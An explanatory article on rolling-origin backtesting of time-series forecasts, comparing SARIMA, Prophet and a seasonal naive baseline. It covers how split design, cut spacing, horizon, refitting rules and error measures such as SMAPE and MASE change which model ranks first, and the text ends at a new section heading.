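# Rolling-origin backtesting of time-series forecasts with SMAPE: how the split design and the error measure change which model ranks first

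## What a backtest compares, and the terms it uses

A backtest tests a forecasting method on past data. The tester hides the latest part of a record, has the method forecast it from the earlier part, and measures how far the forecasts are from what actually happened. People usually run backtests to choose between methods. For example, a retailer might have several *series*, each a sequence of measurements at regular times, such as the monthly sales of one product. The retailer must choose one of two methods to produce the forecasts from next month on.

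Backtests often compare SARIMA (seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average), a statistical model that predicts a series from its own past values and past errors, with Prophet, an open-source tool from Meta that fits a trend, seasonal curves and holiday effects as functions of time. A common error measure is SMAPE, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which expresses each error as a percentage of the average size of the forecast and the actual value. The logic of the test is the same for any pair of methods and any error measure. Most backtesting rules apply the principle in Armstrong's *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001) that methods should be tested in the situations in which people will use them, and against reasonable alternatives.

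### Why a close fit to the past does not settle the choice

A closer fit to the full history doesn't show which method will forecast better, because flexibility alone can produce a close fit. A polynomial with 48 coefficients passes exactly through 48 monthly values, but typically gives an absurd forecast for month 49. Teaching slides from DHIS2, an open-source health-data platform, state that enough parameters always allow a perfect fit, and that overfitting is just as bad as missing a real pattern.

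That is an extreme case, but ordinary methods show the same thing. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, took 1,045 monthly series from the M3 Competition, a large forecasting contest, and set aside the last 18 months of each. They recorded how closely each method fitted the earlier months (the mean squared error as a percentage of the squared mean of the series) and then how well it forecast one month ahead. Six of their methods, in order of fit:

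| Method | Fit error (%) | SMAPE of forecasts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Radial basis function network | 1.66 | 9.57 |
| Regression tree | 1.74 | 10.28 |
| Multi-layer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 2.11 | 8.39 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.30 | 7.12 |
| ARIMA (the family to which SARIMA belongs) | 2.59 | 7.19 |
| Naive 2 (last value, adjusted for season) | 3.66 | 8.58 |

Although the two methods at the top fit best, their forecasts are the worst, less accurate even than those of Naive 2, a very simple method. To explain this, Makridakis and colleagues point out that the criterion used to choose an ARIMA model's form penalizes each extra parameter, while the networks had no comparable penalty.

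Neural networks performed poorly in that table, but those results date from 2018. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, compared 24 forecasting configurations on 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, and found that Chronos-2, a large neural network pretrained on other series, was the most accurate one day ahead. The argument against choosing a model by its fit still doesn't depend on which family of methods is most accurate.

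### Why the split has to follow time

Forecasts should be tested on data withheld from the fit, but with a time series that data should not be chosen at random. In much of machine learning, people draw 80% of the records at random for training and test on the other 20%. This is reasonable for photographs of unrelated objects, since one record carries little information about another. In a time series, a random draw might put July 2024 in the test set and leave June and August in the training set. July can then be estimated by interpolating between its neighbours, whereas someone forecasting July in practice would not have a figure for August. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) describes the same effect in hourly data, where neighbouring hours share the same weather and a random split fills the training set with near-copies of the test hours.

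Splitting the data at random instead of by time can reverse the ranking of models. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, predicted the fuel consumption of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from its speed, its draught, the wind and the waves, using sensor records at one-second intervals. They split the same records 80:20 into training and test sets, once at random and once in time order. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the mean, and negative for worse ones. Under the random split, Random Forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, scored 0.99 and 0.98, while ridge regression, a linear model, scored 0.80. Under the chronological split, the tree methods fell to −0.36 and −0.10, and ridge regression rose to 0.84.

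Repeating the random split with ten different draws gave no warning: the results barely moved. A wrong split can be wrong very consistently.

This result may not fully carry over to monthly sales. The ship study was a regression on conditions at the same moment, not a forecast, and its adjacent records, one second apart, are close to duplicates. Chittamuru and colleagues expect comparatively little harm in daily reports. The direction of the error does carry over, and it favours methods flexible enough to memorise local detail.

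*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) lists further objections to random splits. A random draw might remove every Sunday from the training data of a daily series, leaving the model no data from which to learn how Sundays differ. It also leaves gaps in the series, which methods like exponential smoothing cannot handle properly because they process the values in order.

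They also report an exception for purely autoregressive models, which predict only from a fixed number of recent values. Random cross-validation, in which each randomly drawn portion of the data serves once as the test set, is valid for these models if the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time) and the model's errors are uncorrelated. They prefer it for very short series because it uses every observation for both training and testing. The exception is of little help here because SARIMA usually uses past errors as well as past values, Prophet uses no recent values, and most sales series have a trend or a season.

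*Leakage* is information from the test period reaching the training data. Splitting a series in time order removes the main source of leakage but not every source. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that smoothing or normalising the whole series before splitting it is enough to cause leakage. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured a subtler form on 1,462 daily temperatures. They trained a neural network on short windows of consecutive days, built either before or after splitting the data. Windows built before the split can straddle a boundary and bring test values into training. In ten-fold cross-validation with the folds in time order, this made the error look up to 20.5% smaller (2.30, compared with 2.89 when the windows were built after the split). With a single ordered split, the distortion typically stayed below 5%.

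Test data can also leak into pretrained networks like Chronos-2, because the test period of a public series may already be in their training data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) discusses this problem and notes that forecasting competitions try to avoid it by scoring forecasts against unpublished data. SARIMA and Prophet are fitted from scratch to each series, so this kind of leakage doesn't affect them.

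### One pass through the procedure

The *training cut*, which the forecasting literature calls the forecast origin, is the last date whose data a method may use. The *horizon* is the number of time steps the method forecasts after the cut. The *holdout* is the set of observations after the cut, which the tester withholds from the method and uses to score it. The test scores a *point forecast*, which is a single predicted number for each future time rather than a range or a distribution. If the cut is at time t, the forecast for h steps later is ŷ(t+h | t), and its error is the observed value minus the forecast, y(t+h) − ŷ(t+h | t).

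An invented product has 48 monthly sales figures, from January 2022 to December 2025, and the forecast horizon is three months. The first training cut is at the end of March 2025. The backtest fits method A to the 39 months up to that date, and the method forecasts 104, 110 and 121 units for April, May and June. Actual sales are 100, 115 and 118 units, so the absolute errors are 4, 5 and 3 units, an average of 4. The backtest scores method B on the same three months. It then moves the cut to the end of June, refits both methods on 42 months and scores their forecasts for July to September. It repeats this with the cut at the end of September, then averages each method's three scores.

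| Training cut | Months in training set | Holdout | Mean error, A | Mean error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 39 | April–June | 4 | 7 |
| June 2025 | 42 | July–September | 5 | 6 |
| September 2025 | 45 | October–December | 12 | 5 |
| Average | | | 7 | 6 |

This procedure is a *rolling-origin backtest*. A *static split* uses only one training cut. The training set above is an *expanding window* because it keeps its first date and grows with each cut. A *sliding window* would stay the same length, dropping the oldest months as it moved forward.

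In the invented numbers, method A ranks first with a single split at the end of June, but method B ranks first by a wide margin with one at the end of September. A wins at two of the three cuts but has the worse average because it did badly in the autumn. A may really be worse at the end of the year, or something odd may have happened in October that will never recur. Svetunkov (2025) explains in *Rolling Origin* that the technique is used because, with only one cut, an outlier or a shift in level can put a poor model ahead of a more appropriate one. Using three cuts is better than using one, but three is still a small number.

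Serious backtests are larger. Neupane, for example, placed 48 cuts one week apart and forecast 30 days from each for all 38 houses, giving 54,720 forecasts per configuration. The test period spans 359 days. Because the horizon is much longer than the step between cuts, a day typically appears in four or five consecutive holdouts, so these forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

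Terms vary by field. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), a study of daily air-pollution forecasts, uses "static split" and "rolling-origin" in the sense given here. Others call the rolling version time-series cross-validation, and researchers who work on data streams call it prequential evaluation. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) refers to "pseudo-out-of-sample" tests. The word "pseudo" is apt because the holdout comes after the training data but has already happened when the test is run, so the person running it may well have chosen the candidate methods after looking at the whole record.

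### The choices that the procedure leaves open

Hewamalage and colleagues trace an early description of rolling-origin testing to Armstrong and Grohman in 1972, but the framework comes from Tashman's 2000 review, *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*. Tashman observed that researchers had paid attention to which series and error measures to use but had not formally analysed how to carry out the test, which made their studies hard to replicate or compare. For a single series, Tashman recommended rolling the origin, re-estimating the model's coefficients and using more than one test period. For studies of many series, Tashman asked for precisely described groups of similar series, with clear differences between groups.

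Tashman also complained that few forecasting programs could run such tests adequately, but that has changed. Hyndman's *tsCV*, a function for the statistical language R, returns the errors from every cut, with one column for each step of the horizon. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) describes a similar tool inside Prophet. These tools run whatever design the tester specifies, so the tester still has several decisions to make.

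Designing a backtest starts with choosing how many cuts to make, how far apart to place them, and which seasons they fall in. The horizon should match the decision the forecasts serve. A buyer who orders stock three months ahead learns little from a test of one-month forecasts, because recent ups and downs matter most at short range, and trend and season matter most at long range. A backtest also needs a refitting rule, which sets whether each method re-estimates its coefficients at every cut or keeps the old ones and only takes in the new data.

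The result of a backtest also depends on how the tester chooses each model's settings. If the tester tries twenty versions of SARIMA and reports the one with the best score on the holdout, the holdout has been used as training data. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* recommends searching for settings on time-ordered splits inside the training period and using the test period only once. Comparing a carefully tuned SARIMA with Prophet on its default settings partly measures how much work went into each.

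The error measure can change which method ranks first even when the forecasts stay the same. When Makridakis and colleagues averaged errors over all 18 months of the horizon, the Theta method, a simple statistical technique, ranked first by SMAPE and ARIMA ranked sixth. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a method's error by that of a seasonal naive forecast on the training data. By MASE, ARIMA ranked first, with 0.89 against 0.90 for the runner-up.

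The tester must also choose how to combine the errors. In the invented sales figures, A ranks first if we count wins, but B does if we take the mean. With many series, the tester must also decide whether a product that sells ten units a month should count as much as one that sells ten thousand.

Last, the tester has to judge whether the gap between the averages is larger than chance would produce. Averages of seven and six units, from three cuts on one series, are very weak evidence of a real difference. In Neupane's much larger test, Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of all 23 alternatives at one day ahead, but at one week its differences from three of them were not statistically significant.

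## Choosing the training cuts, the horizon and the refitting rule

Suppose a product has 60 monthly sales figures, from January 2021 to December 2025, and the retailer wants to know whether SARIMA or Prophet forecasts it better six months ahead. An obvious layout puts three training cuts half a year apart:

| Training cut | Months in training set | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 42 | July–December 2024 |
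| December 2024 | 48 | January–June 2025 |
| June 2025 | 54 | July–December 2025 |

This layout has a flaw that can make the wrong method rank first, even though the holdouts do not overlap, the last one ends at the latest observation, and the shortest training set covers three and a half years. Each number in the layout also needs a justification.

### The horizon

The horizon comes first because it limits the other choices. The last cut has to leave room for a full holdout, so it can't be later than June 2025 with a six-month horizon or December 2024 with a twelve-month horizon.

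Matching the horizon to the decision can also mean leaving some of the forecasts out of the score. Say the supplier needs three months to deliver, and each order has to cover the three months after that. The size of the order then depends on sales in months four to six. The forecasts for months one to three can't change the order, because the retailer has already ordered that stock. If a test averages the errors over all six months, half of those errors come from forecasts that nobody will use, and those forecasts are probably easier to make. It would be better to forecast six months and score only the last three.

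When the data arrive also matters. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model built on summaries of the whole day. It can't run before midnight, so for staff who work from nine to five it is in effect a same-day model. Monthly sales have the same problem. If the accounts for June close on 10 July, nobody can use June's figure to forecast July on 30 June. A backtest that uses it anyway favours methods that rely heavily on the latest value, here SARIMA rather than Prophet.

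The ranking can also change with the *lead time*, the number of steps between the cut and the period being forecast. In Neupane's benchmark of household electricity use, an automatically chosen ARIMA model had an error 23.5% below that of a seasonal naive forecast at one day ahead, compared with 20.8% below for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. Averaged over 30 days, LightGBM did better, with an error 19.2% below the naive forecast's, compared with 17.5% below for ARIMA. The gaps are small, but a retailer who used the one-day scores to choose a model for planning a month would have chosen the less accurate of the two.

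### How many cuts, and which months they cover

Two of the three holdouts in the 60-month layout cover July to December, and only one covers January to June. The average over the cuts therefore gives the second half of the year double weight. This matters whenever one method is better before Christmas and the other in spring. Here are invented SMAPE scores for two methods:

| | July–Dec 2024 | Jan–June 2025 | July–Dec 2025 | Mean of the three cuts | Mean with equal weight for each half-year |
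|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 12% | 6% | 12% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Method B | 10% | 9% | 10% | 9.7% | 9.5% |

Method B wins the backtest, but method A is more accurate over a whole year.

Dropping the June 2024 cut would correct the weights but leave only two cuts. Adding a cut at the end of December 2023 would also correct them. The four holdouts would then cover every month of 2024 and 2025 exactly once, but the first training set would have only 36 months.

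More cuts also make the result depend less on any one unusual period. In Neupane's test with 48 weekly cuts, the scaled error (MASE) over the week after the cut of 24 November 2024 was 0.49, one of the lowest of the year. For the next cut, on 1 December, it was 1.17, because the heating season had started and none of the models had predicted the change. A test with a single cut could have given either figure, depending on which Sunday the data ended.

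Tashman asked for enough forecasts at each lead time, and for errors that do not depend on one phase of the business cycle. A single cut on a single series provides neither, because it yields only one forecast for each lead time and all of them fall in the same few months. Lengthening the horizon would give more errors, but Hewamalage and colleagues object that this mixes very different forecasts. They accept a single cut mainly in competitions such as M3 and M4, where the series do not share the same dates.

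A common rule of thumb is to test on at least one full year. Zanotti (2025) followed it in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* so that the results would not depend on any one season. The rule is good, but with rolling cuts it does not guarantee that every calendar month gets equal weight. Suppose we reserve the calendar year 2025 of the 60-month series and move the cut forward one month at a time. With six-month holdouts, seven cuts fit, from December 2024 to June 2025. June and July each appear in six of the seven holdouts, while January and December each appear in one. For a retailer with a Christmas peak, the most important month then has little effect on the score. To weight the months equally, the cuts themselves must cover a full year.

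### How far apart to place the cuts

Twelve cuts one month apart meet that condition. In the 60-month series, the first cut is at the end of July 2024, with 43 months of training data, and the last is at the end of June 2025, with 54. Each method makes 72 forecasts. Each calendar month is forecast six times, once at each lead time from one to six months, so no season gets extra weight.

The drawback is that neighbouring holdouts share five of their six months, so the 72 forecasts cover only 17 different months, from August 2024 to December 2025. If a strike halved sales in March 2025, it would spoil six of each method's forecasts. As with Neupane's overlapping holdouts, any test of the difference between two methods has to allow for this overlap. The months also count unequally, since March 2025 is forecast six times and August 2024 only once.

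Cuts that lie far apart avoid the overlap but make the effect of the horizon hard to separate from the effect of the season. With cuts only in June and December, every forecast for January or July is made one month ahead, and every forecast for June or December is made six months ahead. If the error is largest at six months, we can't tell whether the methods get worse at longer horizons or June and December are harder to forecast.

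Neupane's benchmark, which uses the public data set ESHED-38, has this problem on a weekly scale. All its cuts fall on a Sunday, so the first day ahead is always a Monday, and days 5, 12, 19 and 26 are always Fridays. The MASE of the benchmark's main ensemble, an average of seven methods, rises from 0.64 on day 1 to 0.83 on day 30, with peaks on those four Fridays. Friday is the main day of the weekend in Erbil, when consumption is higher and less regular. The ensemble's MASE averages 0.81 on Fridays, 0.76 on the other days and 0.72 on Tuesdays.

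Neupane reports and explains the Friday peaks. The weekly spacing also means that the benchmark's one-day-ahead ranking, with Chronos-2 in first place, is based entirely on Mondays. The ranking may well hold for the rest of the week, but this design can't show it. Forty-two cuts spaced eight days apart would, because they would put six cuts on each day of the week. They would span 328 days, one day less than the 48 weekly cuts.

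Weekly spacing is still right if a planner produces forecasts every Sunday evening. The one-day-ahead forecast will then always be for a Monday, and the test should copy that. A retailer who orders only in June and December should likewise test from those months, even though this leaves few cuts. For most monthly series the forecaster updates every month, so monthly cuts are the natural choice.

A tester who is short of data can also let the cuts continue after the last full holdout. In Svetunkov's worked example, a series has 25 observations and the horizon is three steps. Eight cuts with full holdouts have to start at observation 15. If the holdouts can shrink at the end, the eight cuts can start at observation 17, which leaves more data for the first fit. These cuts produce eight forecasts one step ahead, seven two steps ahead and six three steps ahead, so a plain average over all of them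 gives more weight to the shorter lead times. Svetunkov also warns that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because they come from different cuts.

### The first training set, and what Prophet does by default

The earliest cut has to leave enough history to fit the models. For a monthly series with a yearly pattern, the minimum is 24 months, because each calendar month then appears twice and the model has some way of telling a seasonal peak from a one-off. SARIMA needs more in practice, because it usually works on *seasonal differences*, each month's value minus the value twelve months before, and these use up the first year of data. A training set of 42 months leaves 30 differences, 24 months leaves 12, and 18 months leaves 6.

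Prophet's own backtesting function can go down to 18. Duong, Taylor and Letham (2026), in *Automatic Forecasting Procedure*, the manual for the R version of Prophet, give its defaults. The last cut lies one horizon before the end of the data. The function works backwards from there in steps of half a horizon, until the training set would be shorter than three horizons. With a six-month horizon this means a cut every three months and a minimum of 18 months of training data. For the 60-month series the cuts would run from June 2025 back to June 2022, 13 in all. (The function measures time in days from the first date stamp, so with monthly data the earliest cut can narrowly miss the limit. That leaves 12 cuts and 21 months, which is still less than two years.)

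In the source code of Prophet's Python version, `cross_validation()` sets the first training period by default to three horizons or the model's longest seasonal cycle, whichever is longer. It also warns if the tester sets a period shorter than that cycle. This helps when the horizon is short. For daily data with a yearly pattern and a 30-day horizon, the manual's rule allows a first training set of 90 days, while the Python default is a year. The default for the 60-month series doesn't change, because 18 months is already longer than one yearly cycle.

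The table compares these defaults with the other layouts for the same series. December represents any month the retailer cares about. If the forecasts were spread evenly across the months, 8% would fall in December.

| Layout | Training months | Forecasts per method | Different months scored | Forecasts for December | Lead times for December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cuts, six months apart | 42–54 | 18 | 18 | 2 (11%) | 6 |
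| 4 cuts, six months apart | 36–54 | 24 | 24 | 2 (8%) | 6 |
| 7 cuts, one month apart | 48–54 | 42 | 12 | 1 (2%) | 6 |
| 12 cuts, one month apart | 43–54 | 72 | 17 | 6 (8%) | 1 to 6 |
| Prophet's defaults, 13 cuts | 18–54 | 78 | 42 | 7 (9%) | 3 and 6 |

The defaults score far more months than any other layout here and spread the forecasts almost evenly over the year. Consecutive holdouts overlap by three months, which is less than with monthly cuts. However, the early cuts leave six of the 13 training sets with less than three years of data, while the model the retailer will use has five. Nearly half of the score therefore measures how well the methods forecast a young product. That suits somebody who launches products often, but not somebody forecasting an established one.

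The function accepts a first training length, a spacing between cuts or a complete list of cut dates. The list is the safest choice when the model being compared with Prophet runs in other software, because the tester can give both models the same dates. Otherwise the tester can easily end up comparing Prophet's average error over 13 cuts with SARIMA's average error over a different set.

### Expanding or sliding window

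With an expanding window, all the training sets in the 60-month series start in January 2021. With a sliding window of 42 months, the training sets for the three cuts would start in January 2021, July 2021 and January 2022.

For a series this short, the expanding window is usually better. It uses all the data and matches what the retailer will do in practice, since few people discard a third of a five-year record. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend it for short series, and Zanotti considers it the only reasonable option for weekly sales records of about three years.

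The argument for a sliding window is that old data can mislead a model. If shop closures in the pandemic distorted sales in 2021, a model trained on 2021 may learn a seasonal pattern that no longer exists. How much this matters depends on the method. Exponential smoothing gives little weight to the distant past, so Hewamalage and colleagues expect the choice of window to make no difference to it. Prophet is more affected because it fits its seasonal curve to the whole training set, where a distorted year counts as much as a recent one. SARIMA is in between because it estimates its coefficients from the whole window but builds each forecast on the latest values.

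A sliding window also makes the cuts easier to compare, because the training length stays fixed. With an expanding window, a method may improve from one cut to the next because it has more training data or because the later months are easier to forecast.

Research on data streams supports sliding windows more strongly. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Gama and others, which found that testing with an expanding window overestimates the error, and a 2019 comparison by Hidalgo and others in which the sliding window did best. Both studies concern models that learn continuously from long streams, where dropping old records does little harm, but it does a lot of harm when there are only 60 monthly values. A compromise is to let the window grow to a chosen length and then slide it.

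The window can differ between methods. Neupane fitted the ARIMA models to only the most recent 730 days because the automatic model search took too long on the full record. In that case the window is a setting of the method, and the tester should choose it like any other setting, using data from before the cut.

### Refitting at every cut, or only updating the data

Tashman used *recalibrating* for re-estimating a model's coefficients at a new cut, and *updating* for keeping the old coefficients while supplying the new data. Suppose a model forecasts next month's sales as 100 units plus half the difference between the latest month's sales and 100. The tester estimated the 100 and the half in June 2024, and the product sells 120 units in December 2024. Updating gives a January forecast of 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Recalibrating might change the 100 to 104 and the 0.5 to 0.6, giving 104 + 0.6 ×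 16 = 113.6.

Updating Prophet without refitting it has no effect. Its forecast for January 2025 depends only on the date and the curves it has already fitted, so adding the December figure does not change it. If a tester fits both models once and then only adds new data, SARIMA's forecasts take each new month into account, while Prophet's still come from the June 2024 fit. This would make Prophet look worse than it needs to, so a comparison of the two methods should refit both at every cut.

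Computing time is rarely an obstacle with statistical models. Neupane's ARIMA models needed 17 minutes for 38 homes and 48 cuts, with a refit at every fourth cut. One monthly series with twelve cuts needs much less computation. Computing time becomes a serious problem for retailers with huge numbers of products, the setting in which Zanotti studied refitting.

Zanotti asked whether *global* models, which learn a single set of coefficients from thousands of series, need frequent refits. SARIMA and Prophet are *local* models, which are fitted separately to each series. The study tested ten global models (five machine-learning methods and five neural networks) on 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Only eight of the models ran on the Walmart data because of the computation required. The test period was 364 days for the daily data and 52 weeks for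 the weekly data, with horizons of 28 days and 13 weeks. The cut moved one step at a time with an expanding window. Zanotti varied the interval between refits from one week to the whole test year for the daily data, and from one week to 52 for the weekly data.

For most models, the refitting interval hardly affected accuracy. Even when Zanotti fitted a model once and used it for a year, its error grew by less than 5%. On the Walmart data, the differences between intervals were not statistically significant. On the weekly data, refitting less often than every week improved accuracy significantly. Refitting monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%, although the neural networks saved much less on the daily data.

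Zanotti also looked for the best refitting interval for each series, which was three to four weeks for the Walmart data and eight to ten weeks for the other set. These figures deserve less trust than the main result because Zanotti picked the interval with the lowest error after seeing all the errors, and some interval will always have the lowest error, even by chance. Zanotti acknowledges that the main result is also limited because demand in both collections was fairly stable. A model not refitted for a year would do worse if customers' habits changed in the meantime.

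A follow-up study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), is more relevant for SARIMA. It added a third collection (2,557 daily series from the M4 competition) and two local methods (automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA). As the interval between refits grew, the global models again performed well, while the local ones steadily lost accuracy. But the local models' forecasts also became more stable, meaning that the forecast for a given date changed less from one cut to the next.

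This makes sense because a few new observations barely change coefficients estimated from thousands of series but can change those estimated from one. However, Zanotti reports that Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) found that updating exponential smoothing models less often did no harm. Neither of Zanotti's studies included Prophet. Refitting at every cut is the safe choice for local models, and a tester who refits less often should at least refit both equally often.

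Many benchmarks don't refit every model on the same schedule. Neupane refitted the local and tree-based models every 28 days, used the pretrained networks without further training, and trained the other neural networks only once, before the test year. At one week ahead, the best network trained from scratch had an error about 1% larger than automatic exponential smoothing's. Zanotti's results suggest that a year without refitting can increase error by up to 5%, so the 1% gap may reflect the refitting rule as much as the method.

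### Rolling cuts and cross-validation as estimates of the error

A backtest should also estimate the size of future errors, and researchers have long disagreed about whether rolling cuts do this better than cross-validation. The strongest alternative to rolling cuts is *blocked* cross-validation, which Hewamalage and colleagues trace to Racine (2000) and Bergmeir and Benítez (2012). It divides the series into consecutive blocks and tests on each block in turn, training on all the others. With the 60-month series and one block per year, a model tested on 2022 would be trained on 2021 and 2023 to 2025.

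Cross-validation scores every month and trains every model on 48 months, whereas rolling cuts start from shorter training sets. However, it can train a model on data from after the months being forecast. This does little harm in one exceptional case, a purely autoregressive model on a stationary series with uncorrelated errors. If the errors are correlated, cross-validation underestimates them. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend checking for this correlation with the Ljung-Box test.

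Cerqueira and colleagues (2020) found that blocked cross-validation gave the best estimates for autoregressive models on stationary series. On series whose behaviour changes over time, methods that keep the test data after the training data did better. Hewamalage and colleagues accept the second result only with reservations, because the comparison included a random forest and other models that can't follow a trend on their own, and Cerqueira and colleagues didn't remove the trends first. Hewamalage and colleagues argue that if the tester first removes a predictable trend and season, cross-validation may work on what is left.

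Researchers cite the 2012 paper by Bergmeir and Benítez for opposite purposes. Hewamalage and colleagues cite it for blocked cross-validation, while Zanotti and Neupane both cite it in support of rolling cuts.

SARIMA and Prophet models of monthly sales usually fall outside the autoregressive exception, so rolling cuts are the right way to compare them. The resulting error is still only an estimate, and it may be somewhat too high because the tested models had 43 to 54 months of data and the final one will have 60. It can also be far too low if, for example, a competitor opens next door in 2026 and sales drop to a new level, because cuts in earlier years can't measure the errors that follow.

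## Setting up SARIMA, Prophet and a baseline

Once the cuts and the horizon are fixed, the tester needs three programs that each take a training window and return six monthly forecasts. The baseline needs no decisions, but the tester has to choose one of hundreds of possible SARIMA models and choose Prophet's settings, which can change its forecasts a great deal.

### The seasonal naive baseline

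The seasonal naive forecast for July 2025 is the sales figure for July 2024. For monthly data and a horizon of up to a year, the formula is ŷ(t+h | t) = y(t+h−12). The method has no coefficients to tune, so its error shows how hard the series is to forecast.

Suppose SARIMA has a SMAPE of 14% and Prophet 15%. If the baseline scores 25%, both models are useful and the choice between them may be worth some thought. If the baseline scores 13%, the retailer should use last year's figures as its forecast instead of either model.

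Complicated methods can lose to simple ones when the simple forecast is already the best possible. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus pure noise. The best forecast is then to repeat the last value, and any method that beats it in a test does so by luck. They also complain that papers at leading machine-learning conferences compare new methods with non-seasonal benchmarks on seasonal data, which makes even weak methods look good.

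If sales grow 10% a year, the seasonal naive forecast is always a year behind, so beating it proves little. *Forecasting at Scale* (Taylor and Letham, 2017), the paper that introduced Prophet, also uses the last value and the average of the history as baselines. Both are easy to add.

### How SARIMA works

George Box and Gwilym Jenkins developed ARIMA methods for business data in the 1970s (Nau, 2014, *Introduction to ARIMA models*). An ARIMA model uses past values (*autoregressive* terms) and past forecast errors (*moving average* terms), and *integrated* means that it works on differences between values. SARIMA adds the same parts at seasonal intervals.

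Differencing removes patterns that make a series non-stationary. The sequence 100, 103, 106, 109 has a trend, but its month-to-month differences are all 3. A seasonal difference, taken over twelve months, removes a yearly pattern that repeats unchanged.

A SARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)m model differences the series d times from month to month, then uses p past values and q past errors. P, D and Q are the corresponding counts at steps of a whole season, and m is the length of the season, 12 for monthly data. Penn State's *Seasonal Models* uses cooling fan sales to explain why a model needs both sets of terms. Last month's sales help to predict this month's, and so do sales in the same month a year ago.

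A common concrete case, which Gu (2024), in *Seasonal Models*, uses as an example, is (0,1,1)(0,1,1)12. Multiplied out, with e for the one-step forecast errors, it is:

y(t) = y(t−1) + y(t−12) − y(t−13) + e(t) − θ·e(t−1) − Θ·e(t−12) + θΘ·e(t−13)

Suppose a shop sold 130 units in December 2025, 90 in January 2025 and 120 in December 2024, and the model has to forecast January 2026. Sales fell by 30 from December 2024 to January 2025, so the model starts from 130 − 30 = 100. It then corrects for past forecast errors, here with θ = 0.5 and Θ = 0.6. If December 2025 came in 8 units above its forecast, the model treats half of that error as temporary and subtracts 4. If January 2025 came in 5 units below its forecast, the model treats 60% of that error as temporary and adds 3. With no error in December 2024, the forecast is 99. For February 2026, the model uses its January forecast in place of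 the missing sales figure and sets the unknown January error to zero.

### How software picks the orders

Few people choose the six numbers by hand. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, describe the procedure behind `auto.arima`, a widely used function in R. It settles the differencing first. One statistical test checks whether the seasonal pattern changes enough over time to justify a seasonal difference. Another checks whether the series still wanders, and the function takes a further difference each time the answer is yes. Both tests start from the assumption that no difference is needed, because too many differences harm forecasts. (Hyndman and Khandakar note that not everybody agrees.)

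The function then chooses p, q, P and Q by minimising Akaike's information criterion:

AIC = −2 log L + 2(p + q + P + Q + k)

L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted model makes the observed data, and k is 1 if the model has a constant term and 0 otherwise. An extra coefficient has to raise log L by more than 1 to lower the AIC. Fitting every combination would take too long, so the function fits four starting models, keeps the best, and tries up to seventeen close variations on it. Whenever a variation has a lower AIC, it replaces the current model, and the search stops when no variation is better.

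We can't use AIC to choose between SARIMA and Prophet. We also can't use it to choose the amount of differencing, because differencing changes the data used to calculate the likelihood. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that, in long series, minimising AIC amounts to minimising the squared error one step ahead. The retailer wants forecasts up to six months ahead.

### How Prophet works

Prophet adds up functions of the date:

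y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + ε(t)

Here g is the trend, s the seasonal pattern, h the effect of holidays, and ε the error, treated as noise. Taylor and Letham call this "a curve-fitting exercise" and contrast it with models like ARIMA, which describe how each value depends on earlier ones. In return, Prophet fits quickly, handles missing months, and has settings that people without statistical training can understand.

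The default trend is a line that can bend at certain dates, called *changepoints*:

g(t) = m + k·t + Σ δⱼ · max(0, t − sⱼ)

The line starts at level m with slope k. At each changepoint sⱼ, the slope changes by δⱼ. The forecast continues the line at the slope it has after the last changepoint.

With many possible changepoints, the trend line could follow every small fluctuation in the data. Prophet prevents this with a *prior*, a distribution assumed for the coefficients before the model is fitted. The prior on each δⱼ is a Laplace distribution centred on zero with scale τ. This adds a penalty of |δⱼ|/τ for each bend, which keeps most bends close to zero. According to the documentation page *Trend Changepoints*, Prophet by default spreads 25 potential changepoints evenly over the first 80% of the history and sets τ to 0.05. The last 20% has none, so that fluctuations at the end of the record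 don't tilt the forecast.

A larger τ always improves the fit to the training data, so that fit can't be used to choose τ. Grafana's *Advanced forecast model configuration* warns that if τ is very large, the trend can absorb the yearly seasonality, and if it is very small, the model treats real trend changes as noise. It suggests a range of 0.001 to 0.5.

For the seasons, Prophet uses a Fourier series, a sum of smooth waves:

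s(t) = Σ [aₙ·cos(2πnt/P) + bₙ·sin(2πnt/P)], for n from 1 to N

P is the length of the cycle, 365.25 days for a yearly pattern. The wave with n = 1 rises and falls once a year, the one with n = 2 twice, and so on. Taylor and Letham found that N = 10 works well for yearly patterns, which gives 20 coefficients. Monthly data can't use that many, since 11 numbers are enough to describe how twelve months differ from their average. A second prior limits the effect of the extra coefficients by pulling all the wave coefficients towards zero, but a smaller N is worth trying.

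Prophet fits a separate coefficient for each holiday, using dates the user supplies. It applies a holiday only on its exact date, so if the June figure in a monthly series is dated 1 June, the tester has to move any June holiday to that date.

### A 20% drop two months before the cut

SARIMA forecasts from the latest values and Prophet from a curve fitted to the whole series, so a recent change affects their forecasts differently.

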